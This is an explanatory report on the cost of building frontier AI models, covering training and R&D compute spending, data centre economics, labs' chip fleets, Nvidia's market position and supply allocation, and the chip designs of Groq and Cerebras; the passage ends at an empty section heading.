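# Chips, capital and the number of companies that can build frontier AI models

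## What it costs to build a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The companies, or divisions of larger companies, that train these models are called frontier developers, or labs. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind are among the best known. All labs need large numbers of accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Compute is the computing capacity these chips supply, whether for developing models or running them.

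New accelerators are much faster than old ones, so a count of chips can mislead. Analysts instead count in H100-equivalents (H100e). One Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip, counts as 1, and a chip with twice its computing power counts as 2. The conversion uses the peak speed on the specification sheet, and actual performance may differ, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, and its staff produce most public estimates of what labs spend.

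This discussion uses three terms from economics. A fixed cost does not depend on how much a company sells. Training a model, for example, costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. A sunk cost is one that a company cannot recover if it leaves the market. Training costs are mostly sunk as well as fixed, since few buyers will pay much for a model that rivals have overtaken, whereas a company that owns its chips can rent them out or sell them. Capital intensity is the amount of money that a company must invest or commit for each dollar of revenue, and it is very high for frontier AI. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, against revenue of $17 billion in its latest quarter.

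### Four kinds of spending

A lab's costs fall into four categories: the final training run, research and experiments, inference, and staff. The final training run produces the released model. Before that run, the lab spends money on research and experiments, which consist of smaller trial runs, generating synthetic training data, and training models it never releases. Inference means running a finished model to answer users or carry out tasks, and it is the only one of the four costs that rises and falls directly with sales.

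Company accounts do not separate the cost of the final training run from the cost of experiments, so the two usually appear together as R&D compute. Epoch AI assembled these figures for Anthropic and two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| US$ million | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
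|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Compute took about 70% of spending at Anthropic, 57% at MiniMax and 62% at Z.ai. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, which are Chinese companies, come from stock exchange filings. Anthropic's come from press reports of the company's own projections near the end of the year, and Epoch AI considers them somewhat speculative. Anthropic's customers paid $1.8 billion more than it cost to serve them, but that surplus covered less than half of the R&D compute. Investors paid for the rest and for staff. A lab can therefore make money on inference and still lose billions overall. To become profitable, it has to spread its fixed costs over more sales.

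### The price of one training run

The standard way to price a training run starts from the number of arithmetic operations in it. A single addition or multiplication is one FLOP (floating-point operation), and a chip's peak speed is the number of FLOP it can do per second. No chip sustains its peak through a long run, because it spends part of the time waiting for data or for other chips. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak that it achieves. With 3,600 seconds in an hour, the cost is

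cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A training run of 5×10^26 FLOP on H100s would cost about $800 million at $2 per chip-hour. An H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second, so at 35% utilisation one chip completes about 1.25×10^18 FLOP in an hour. The run would therefore need about 400 million chip-hours, or 167 days on a cluster of 100,000 chips.

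The estimate depends heavily on utilisation, hourly price and arithmetic precision. The same run costs $2.8 billion at 15% utilisation and $3 an hour, but $600 million at 35% and $1.50. Chips also work faster on numbers with fewer digits. At a peak of 1.513×10^15 FLOP per second, a figure Epoch AI has used for 8-bit training, the cost at 35% utilisation and $2 an hour falls to about $525 million.

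The worked example is the size of a real model, Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Training it took approximately 5×10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI lists it as the largest training run known. Epoch AI estimated that the run used 246 million H100-hours, which at rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour come to $490 million. A second calculation, based on the depreciation of the chips and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, gave the same sum. The worked example needed 400 million hours for the same amount of computation. To do it in 246 million, the chips would have had to run at 57% of their 16-bit peak, which is high, or use lower precision for part of the work. The inputs to the estimate may also be wrong, since they rest largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague.

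Larger runs have very probably taken place since, but labs have grown secretive about training compute, and Epoch AI has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* follows Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. The most expensive run it shows still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and this figure is best read as a minimum.

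### How fast the cost has grown

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) made the first careful measurement of the trend in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, which estimated the cost of 45 models. They counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The cost of the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval: 2.0 to 3.1). They calculated that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if that growth continued.

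The main method in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) counts the value that hardware loses during a training run as part of the run's cost. The paper puts this loss at about 28% a year as better chips appear, so a $30,000 chip used for three months adds about $2,400. By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million in hardware and energy. Buying the hardware outright cost an estimated $800 million, twenty times as much. The purchase price matters more for who can enter the market because somebody had to pay it before training could start, although a lab that rents its chips can leave that outlay to a cloud company.

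Growth has since been faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), in its November 2026 update, reports that training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. The same page reports that the compute in frontier training runs has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives cost growth of about 3.4 times a year, which is consistent with the reported figure and suggests that better chips have offset some, but far from all, of the growth in compute.

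The estimated cost rose about twelvefold in the 28 months from GPT-4 to Grok 4, roughly tripling each year, which is between the old rate and the new. Starting from Grok 4's $490 million, a record-cost run in December 2026 would cost $1.7 billion at the old rate and $2.8 billion at the new one. These are extrapolations, and no lab has published a figure to check them against.

### Why the final run is the smaller part

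Even $2.8 billion is a small share of what a leading lab now spends on compute in a year. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total R&D compute spending from the stock exchange filings, which covered the year to September 2025 for MiniMax and the year to June 2025 for Z.ai. They matched each period to the models released one quarter later, because a lab pays for a model's development some months before releasing it. Then they priced each model's final run with the formula above, allowing the price of a chip-hour to range from $1.50 to $3.00 and utilisation from 15% to 35% for most training. They used a lower utilisation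 range for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and learns from its score, because chips spend much of that stage generating text, which uses them less efficiently. (The main text gives this range as 5% to 20% and the appendix as 1% to 10%.) They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing 50,000 random combinations of these inputs to show how much the uncertainty in them affects the result. Each draw applied one utilisation and one price to all models, because they reasoned that both depend more on the market and the period than on the model.

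Epoch AI took the OpenAI total from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of that year were projections. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took that to mean two years and so counted $2 billion for 2024. The largest final run in the period was that of GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. The estimated cost of that run ranges from $130 million with every input at its low end to $1.2 billion, or 24% of the R&D total, with every input at its high end.

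Denain and Wu describe the error bars on all three shares as wide. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated spending on final runs in 2025. The median estimate for that model is $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is a lower bound, because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. The shares are also based on spending. Measured in FLOP, they would be larger, because experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do. None of this seems enough to overturn the main result. Final runs come out as a minority of spending at all three companies, even though the companies differ in country, size and business.

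Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final training run. The shares above imply multiples at or above the top of that range, about 4 at MiniMax, 8 at Z.ai and 10 at OpenAI. The figures are not exactly comparable, because a company's R&D budget also pays for basic research and for models it abandons. But a lab has to pay for those too if it wants to stay at the frontier, so the cost of a final run is a poor guide to the cost of competing there. The low training cost that the Chinese lab DeepSeek published for one of its models is a poor guide for the same reason, since it leaves out the earlier research.

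Labs spend this way because a big training run is expensive and its results are uncertain. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in an interview that a lab wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits the money, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Grok 4 may illustrate the risk of scaling up without the right algorithm. It was trained on more data than any model before it, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and some observers suspect it lacked algorithmic improvements that other labs had made.

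If most of the money goes into finding out what works, a company that can learn this from others should avoid much of the cost. It can pick up ideas from publications and rumour, or train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Denain and Wu reasoned that such followers should then spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of large-scale distillation from Claude, fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not, since its share is close to OpenAI's. The evidence covers only three companies and has wide error bars, so it does not establish how much followers save.

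### What a gigawatt costs

Experiments, final training runs and inference all use the same stock of chips, which labs now describe by the electrical power it needs. OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. One gigawatt is roughly enough to power a million American homes.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to operate. The estimate is for a hypothetical facility that is owned by a large American cloud company, draws all its power from the grid, and contains only Nvidia's GB200 servers. As a rough check, the campus that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, which has about 1.1 gigawatts and uses a different make of chip, has an estimated capital cost of $35 billion.

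Epoch AI converted the up-front cost into a yearly charge, based on how long the equipment lasts and the cost of capital, to compare it with the running cost. Each dollar spent on servers and networks becomes 24 cents a year, and each dollar spent on the building becomes 13 cents. The total annual cost is about $8.5 billion, of which servers account for 60%. Electricity, at the model's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, costs about $0.6 billion, or 7% of the total. Power matters to the labs mainly because a site cannot run without a grid connection.

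The least certain assumption in the cost model is how long the chips last. The facility costs about $13 billion a year if the servers and networks last three years, and $7 billion if they last seven. Nobody yet knows which lifespan is closer for chips bought in 2025 and 2026, and their owners bear the risk.

Most labs that do not belong to a larger company rent their compute. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, put the rent for the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic would use in 2026 at $10 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt a year. An owner's cost in Epoch AI's model is $8.5 billion, and the difference plausibly reflects the landlord's profit and the risk it takes that the hardware becomes obsolete early. Renting lets a lab reach the frontier without first finding $38 billion, but a lab with a long contract owes the rent even if its customers leave.

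### How much compute five labs use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has the most complete public comparison of the labs' chip use. It covers the owned and rented chips each lab used in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined. Meta Superintelligence Labs is Meta's frontier division, and SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025 (median, H100e) | 90% interval |
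|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The widths of the intervals depend on the evidence available for each company. OpenAI disclosed its power capacity, which can be converted into H100e with some assumptions about which chips it had, and its reported cloud bill of $16 billion for 2025 gives a similar estimate. SpaceXAI's chips were mostly in two data centres in Memphis that outsiders have studied closely. For DeepMind and Meta, the uncertainty is how much of the parent company's huge fleet goes to the frontier lab, since the rest is used to serve cloud customers or to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute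 at the end of 2025, but DeepMind may have had less available than OpenAI.

The order at the top is therefore uncertain. Epoch AI is more confident that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI. The two intervals overlap, so the table alone would not justify much confidence in that gap, but other evidence supports it. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's, and an internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts and OpenAI's at 1.9. The figures for both companies exclude the chips that cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon use to serve the labs' models to their own customers. Including those chips might add about a quarter to each figure.

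A single training run is small relative to these fleets. The 400 million chip-hours in the worked case would occupy all of OpenAI's December 2025 compute for under ten days, or all of SpaceXAI's for 27 days. No lab can devote all its compute to one run, because it also has to serve customers and test research ideas. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for inference and half for R&D. But all five labs have enough compute for a run on the scale of Grok 4. They differ in how many experiments they can run and how many customers they can serve alongside it.

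The table is also a year old, and these quantities grow several-fold in a year. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 bill, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, now holds an estimated 1.5 million H100e, almost as much as OpenAI's whole fleet at the table's date. SpaceXAI rents part of its capacity to competitors, though.

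### From chip design to developer

Each of these fleets reaches its user through a chain of suppliers, with only one, two or three companies at several links. The largest chip designer is Nvidia, with over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, ahead of Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Most designers own no factories. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands builds. TSMC also attaches high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to the processor, which comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. This memory makes up 63% of the component cost of an AI chip, up from 52% in early 2024, and in late 2025 it was perhaps the tightest constraint on production. Most of the data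 centres that house the finished chips belong to hyperscalers, the largest cloud computing companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, or to specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave. AI developers usually rent the chips, unless they are part of a company like Google or Meta that owns its own. Output can grow only as fast as the slowest link allows, and manufacturers expand cautiously because a new chip factory can cost tens of billions of dollars and take several years to build, and its owner bears the loss if demand collapses in the meantime, as Fortune (2026) points out. So far, demand has grown faster than supply. By May 2026 the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% since the start of the year, which Epoch AI thought was most likely due to purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic.

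## Nvidia: the dominant chip supplier

Nvidia began in California in 1993 as a designer of graphics chips for personal computers, and it now receives a large part of what the world spends on compute. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, it had revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice that of a year earlier, and a net profit of $65.3 billion. Data centre products brought in $107.6 billion of the revenue, up from $22.6 billion in the quarter to April 2024.

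Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8%. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a Chinese business news article about Nvidia's challengers, puts the price of a top Nvidia chip at about $30,000. It also reports that the nearest competitor's margin is about 20 percentage points lower. On those figures, the chip costs Nvidia roughly $7,500 to make. A rival with the lower margin would charge about $16,700 for a chip that cost the same to make.

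The margin may be starting to fall. Nvidia forecasts a margin of 71% to 72% for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs have also led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the fiscal year that begins in early 2027.

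A few buyers provide much of Nvidia's revenue. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion in the October quarter, just over half of the total. In its filing for the six months to 26 July 2026, Nvidia reports that three direct customers provided 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue. Direct customers buy from Nvidia itself and are often manufacturers that build the chips into servers for others, so these three may not be the companies that use the chips. Nvidia also estimates that some indirect customers each account for 10% or more of its revenue, and that one AI developer, which it does not name, contributed "a meaningful amount" of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers.

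The Information's *Nvidia's Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* says that Nvidia's sales increasingly depend on a handful of buyers, some of whom may cut back. The figures for direct customers do not clearly show this trend. The largest direct customer accounted for 22% of revenue in the fiscal year to January 2026, according to Nvidia, and 16% in the following half-year. But these figures don't reliably show who ends up with the chips, so The Information may still be right about the final buyers.

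### Why estimates of its share run from 60% to 90%

Huxiu gives Nvidia about 90% of the accelerator market. *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) cites industry estimates that put its share of high-end data centre chips at around 80%. Estimates of its share of AI computing power are lower. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts it at about three-fifths, and Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025 was about two-thirds.

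The two lower figures measure computing power, regardless of who owns the chips. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, converts each chip to H100 equivalents (H100e) based on its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100e. The total includes chips that Google and Amazon design and use themselves. These provide most of the computing power that Nvidia does not supply, as *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) confirms. Epoch AI leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's custom chips, whose programmes are far smaller, so Nvidia's true share is probably a little lower than these figures.

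Huxiu does not define its 90% figure, but judging by sales figures, it appears to measure spending on chips that anyone can buy. Nvidia's data centre revenue was $89.0 billion in the quarter to July 2026. AMD, the second-largest GPU maker, had $6.7 billion in its latest quarter at about that time. Nvidia had 93% of the combined total. Broadcom, which helps Google, Meta and others turn their own designs into finished chips, expected about $56 billion from that work in 2026, or $14 billion a quarter. Including this lowers Nvidia's share to 81%, close to Koh's figure.

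| What is counted | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|
| Data centre revenue of Nvidia and AMD, mid-2026 | 93% |
| The same, plus custom chips made with Broadcom | 81% |
| Computing power of accelerators delivered, all major designers | 60% to 67% |

The first two rows are rough. Nvidia's revenue includes networking equipment, AMD's includes ordinary server processors, and neither row counts Amazon or Huawei. Still, these two rows account for most of the disagreement, and price accounts for the rest. Google pays Broadcom and other suppliers for its TPUs and avoids Nvidia's margin, so a dollar spent on TPUs buys more computing power than a dollar spent on GPUs. Google's chips therefore make up a larger share of computing power than of spending.

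The higher figure applies to a new lab that wants to buy accelerators outright, since few companies besides Nvidia have sold them. Google has begun to change that by letting customers use TPUs outside its own cloud. The lower figure better measures how much of the world's AI work runs on Nvidia's products.

### CUDA and the cost of leaving it

CUDA is Nvidia's software platform for programming its GPUs. Su Lian Jye, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Koh that CUDA's large collection of ready-made functions spares developers from writing complex ones from scratch. CUDA works only with Nvidia's hardware, so a company that builds its products on it ties its whole codebase to Nvidia. Switching to a rival's chip is then a burden, even if that chip is cheaper or faster.

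Switching from Nvidia's chips to another make is difficult mostly because of the lower layers of the code. AI developers usually describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which can translate the same description for several makes of chip. The framework relies on kernels, small programs that control how a chip carries out one operation. Labs tune their kernels to the memory and circuits of a particular chip, so a new make of chip needs new kernels. Engineers must then check that the model behaves as before, because small differences in rounding can spoil a long training run. They also have to rebuild the tools that find faults and move data between chips.

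The cost of this work is largely fixed, because rewriting a kernel takes as long for a thousand chips as for a million. Suppose, for illustration, that moving to new chips occupies 100 engineers for a year at $1 million each. That $100 million would be about 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and a discount of a few per cent on the new chips would quickly repay it. A startup with $100 million to spend on compute could not afford the same move.

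Anthropic has signed contracts worth tens of billions of dollars for accelerators from Google, Amazon and AMD, according to Huxiu. So CUDA does not lock in the biggest customers, although it can still slow their move to other chips. Smaller companies are much more tied to it, partly because they recruit from a large pool of engineers who already know Nvidia's tools.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, could strengthen or weaken Nvidia's dominance. Nvidia believes demand for these models promotes the use of its products, but warns investors that it could lose sales if people run them mainly on competitors' platforms. In November 2026, it announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing such models.

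### Networking and yearly redesigns

A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips at once. Each chip works on part of the data or the model, and the chips must exchange results at every step before any can continue. If the links between them are slow, expensive processors sit idle. Nvidia sells both the processors and the links, partly because it bought the networking company Mellanox. It also sells complete systems, such as the Vera Rubin NVL72, which connects 72 GPUs in one rack so closely that software can treat them almost as a single processor.

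Slow links between chips raise the cost of training by lowering utilisation. The 5×10^26 FLOP run priced earlier cost about $800 million and took 167 days on 100,000 H100s at 35% utilisation. If a weaker network cut utilisation to 25%, the same run would cost $1.1 billion and take 234 days. A rival whose chip matches the specification of Nvidia's can therefore still lose the sale if its network is slower. The H100e counts above do not reflect this effect because they are based on peak speeds.

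Nvidia also renews its designs almost every year, so a rival that sets out to beat its current chip will usually find a newer one on the market by the time its own is ready. Customers switch to the new designs quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that by January 2026 the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the share from the H100, the standard chip of 2023 and 2024, had fallen below a tenth. Vera Rubin, the next design, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, roughly three times AMD's quarterly data centre revenue.

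Nvidia can afford this pace because its sales are so large. It spent $7.1 billion on research and development in the quarter to July 2026, more than AMD's data centre revenue, but that was only 7.4% of its own revenue. Some of the money went to other products, such as chips for gaming and cars. But chip design is a fixed cost, like model training, and Nvidia spreads it over far more units than anyone else.

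### Why a better design still has to queue

About 150 companies are working on more than 200 AI chip designs, according to Jon Peddie Research figures cited by Huxiu. Nvidia licensed the technology of one of them, Groq, in December 2025. Almost all of these companies need the same few suppliers to make their chips in large numbers.

A modern accelerator combines several pieces of silicon. TSMC first makes the processor in one of its most advanced factories. With ordinary memory, a processor this fast would spend much of its time waiting for data, so it needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips connected by thousands of tiny vertical wires. The stacks have to sit right beside the processor. In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC mounts both on a thin layer of silicon that connects them. This step requires separate equipment with its own limited capacity.

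A chip designer must therefore secure separate allocations of processors, packaging and memory, and it can ship only as many accelerators as the smallest allocation allows. A company with processors for a million accelerators but memory for 200,000 can ship 200,000.

Nvidia has reserved supply years ahead. Its commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. The October figure equals more than three years of Nvidia's production costs at that quarter's rate. The company says the commitments are mainly for memory and manufacturing facilities, and nearly all of the July total falls due by January 2029. The commitments also cover products that Nvidia has not yet released.

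Nvidia's margins make it hard for a rival to outbid it for the same capacity. At a gross margin of 75%, each dollar Nvidia spends on production brings in $4 of sales, compared with about $2.20 at a margin of 55%. When memory is scarce, Nvidia can pay more for it and still profit.

Epoch AI estimates that memory makes up 63% of an AI chip's component cost. A rival that halved the cost of everything else, including the processor, would therefore cut its component bill by less than a fifth. It could save more with a design that needs less memory for the same work, but it would still have to buy that memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. Anthropic, which has been exploring its own chip, has approached SK Hynix for the memory.

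Nvidia's advance buying takes some capacity from others, but it can also add capacity. A large, firm order gives cautious manufacturers a reason to build new factories sooner, because Nvidia takes on some of their risk. Nvidia has warned investors that it may be unable to reduce its commitments if demand disappoints, though it can cancel or reschedule some of them. Other companies can still get chips made, as Google does with large numbers of TPUs. But Google can offer suppliers huge, predictable demand of its own, and few startups can.

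### Who gets scarce chips first

Even Nvidia cannot make as many chips as it could sell. It told investors in its July filing that it was experiencing "certain supply constraints". A supplier in this position can raise prices until demand falls to match supply, or keep prices steady and choose which customers to serve first. Nvidia says its prices generally do not follow short-term changes in its costs. To the extent that they do not follow demand either, Nvidia has to decide which customers get chips first.

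That choice can decide which lab trains on time. If two labs each order 100,000 H100s for the run described above, and one receives all of them while the other receives half, the first finishes in 167 days and the second in 334. The compute in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year, so the largest runs roughly double in size during the extra 167 days. The second lab pays the same amount as the first, but its model is no longer at the frontier when training ends.

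A lab that has to wait for Nvidia chips can rent chips that another company already owns, though rental prices rose in 2026. It can also use TPUs or Trainium if it has already adapted its software. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Most independent labs rent from companies like these. Like Nvidia, these companies decide who gets chips, because they choose how much compute to keep for themselves and how much to offer each tenant.

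Antitrust authorities in China, South Korea, Britain, the EU and the United States have asked Nvidia for information about its "efforts to allocate supply", among many other matters. The requests show that the authorities consider favouritism possible, but they are not findings that it took place. China's authority went further in September 2025, when it published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated unfairly against customers in China by offering them weaker products, in breach of the terms on which China had approved its purchase of Mellanox. But Nvidia offered those products because American export controls barred it from selling the better ones, so the case is little evidence of how it treats customers when it is free to choose.

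Nvidia's sales also suggest that it may be steering scarce chips away from companies that design competing ones. Its revenue from data centre customers other than hyperscalers almost tripled in the year to October 2026, while revenue from hyperscalers grew by about 70%. Nvidia has a motive to favour specialised cloud companies, because their growth makes it less dependent on Google, Amazon and Microsoft. But the smaller customers may simply have wanted more chips, and the hyperscalers were meeting part of their own needs with custom chips. Some hyperscalers also rent computing capacity from the smaller clouds, so some of the chips sold to those clouds serve hyperscalers.

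The first deliveries of Vera Rubin suggest that Nvidia does not punish customers that compete with it. Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure were among the first to receive it, alongside Oracle and two specialised clouds, CoreWeave and Nebius, according to secwatch.observer. Google makes the most successful alternative to Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia probably would not have supplied Google so early if it wanted to punish rivals. Amazon is not on that list, but the list may be incomplete, or Amazon may have chosen to order later.

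Nvidia's influence is easier to document in its contract terms than in its delivery schedule. It gives some customers with strong credit ratings between 90 days and a year to pay, which favours companies that are already large. It also agreed to guarantee part of OpenAI's lease payments at a site in Ohio, provided that all AI equipment there is Nvidia's, with limited exceptions. Both practices can affect who builds and whose chips they use, even if Nvidia doesn't delay any customer's order.

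Nvidia presents its role as widening access. In the July filing, it argues that smaller cloud companies and AI developers have strong demand but cannot get long-term contracts or cheap credit, and that its support lets them serve startups, researchers and governments. Under one such scheme, it has promised to take up to $36 billion of computing capacity from cloud companies if they cannot sell it to others. Nvidia says it was complying with American law in the Chinese case. It lists the regulators' questions about allocation as a business risk but does not explain there how it ranks its customers. It says it expects no material damage from the legal and regulatory inquiries it faces, but that it cannot be sure of the outcome.

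## Groq and Cerebras: two startups that challenged Nvidia

Groq and Cerebras are Californian chip companies that began in 2016 with designs very unlike Nvidia's. Jonathan Ross, who had worked on Google's first TPU, founded Groq, which has no connection with xAI's model Grok. Andrew Feldman and four colleagues founded Cerebras. Each company built hardware that generates text much faster than a GPU can. In December 2025, Groq licensed its technology to Nvidia, which also hired Groq's leaders. Cerebras signed a contract with OpenAI worth more than $20 billion the same month, and sold shares to the public five months later.

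### Why memory speed limits text generation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the chip has to run the text through the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training has set. The weights of a large model don't fit inside an ordinary processor. A GPU therefore keeps them in the high-bandwidth memory beside it and reads them in again for every token. It normally can't start on the next token early, because that token depends on the one before. For a single user, this sets a ceiling on speed:

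maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. To serve one user, Nvidia's B200 has to read all the weights from memory for each token. It reads about 8 terabytes per second, so it can generate at most 114 tokens a second. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, two per weight. At its 8-bit peak of 4.5×10^15 FLOP per second, the B200 could do the arithmetic for 32,000 tokens a second, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity sits idle with one user.

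Operators use the idle capacity by serving many users together. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to everyone's text, which lowers the cost per token, but no one gets an answer sooner. Operators can also split the model among several GPUs that each read their own part. This speeds up each answer until the time the GPUs spend exchanging results cancels the gain.

Speed matters most when a model works through a long task. A coding agent that writes 60,000 tokens takes ten minutes at 100 tokens per second. Cerebras (2026) runs OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens per second, which would cut the time to 80 seconds.

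### Groq's chips and Cerebras's wafer

Both startups replaced high-bandwidth memory with SRAM, which sits on the same silicon as the processor. SRAM is much faster, partly because the data travels a short distance, but it takes up far more space per bit. Groq's first chip holds only 230 megabytes of SRAM and can read it at up to 80 terabytes per second.

A 70-gigabyte model therefore has to be spread over hundreds of Groq chips. Each chip permanently stores one slice of the weights, does its part of the calculation and passes the result to the next, as on an assembly line. Groq's software plans every calculation and transfer in advance, down to the clock cycle, so the chips don't have to spend time checking whether data has arrived.

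The main drawback of this design is its small memory capacity. An operator must buy and power hundreds of chips before it can serve the first user, which is profitable only if many people use the same model. To change models, it has to prepare a new schedule and reload all the chips. While the model is answering, the same small memory must hold the users' conversations as well as the weights. But Groq had its first chip made in an older process at GlobalFoundries, so it did not have to wait for TSMC's best factories or for scarce memory.

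Cerebras got more SRAM onto one chip by making the chip enormous. Manufacturers usually print dozens of copies of a processor on a silicon wafer and cut them apart, but Cerebras keeps the wafer in one piece. Cerebras says in its share-sale prospectus that its current chip, the WSE-3, measures 46,225 square millimetres, 58 times the area of one of the two processors in a B200. The WSE-3 holds 44 gigabytes of SRAM and reads it at 21,000 terabytes per second.

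Earlier attempts to sell a chip the size of a whole wafer had failed, mainly for two reasons. Chip factories print a wafer one small area at a time, with no wiring between the areas, so Cerebras developed a way to add connections across the gaps. Every wafer also has flaws. A manufacturer of small chips can throw away the few that flaws ruin, but Cerebras would have to throw away the whole wafer, so it divides the wafer into 900,000 small cores, includes spares, and routes data around any that don't work.

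| | Groq, first chip | Cerebras WSE-3 | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights (gigabytes) | 0.23 | 44 | 192 |
| Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 80 | 21,000 | 8 |
| Chips needed for 70 billion weights | 305 | 2 | 1 |
| Chips needed for 1 trillion weights | 4,348 | 23 | 6 |

The chip counts assume one byte per weight and leave no room for users' conversations, so real systems need more.

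The WSE-3 has 2,625 times the memory bandwidth of a B200, but Cerebras advertises answers only "up to 15 times faster" than those of leading GPU systems, measured on open-weight models. GPU operators close part of the gap by spreading a model over many chips. Once memory is no longer the bottleneck, other steps limit the speed, such as arithmetic and the transfer of results between wafers.

Cerebras tells investors that it sells "a premium solution" and that competitors' systems may cost less by some measures. Its machines need liquid cooling and other equipment that many data centres lack, so the buildings often need a costly refit. Its software is currently tuned to a few kinds of model, mainly language models and models that interpret images, and Cerebras warns that it would need time to adapt if developers significantly changed how they build models.

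### Why the challengers chose inference

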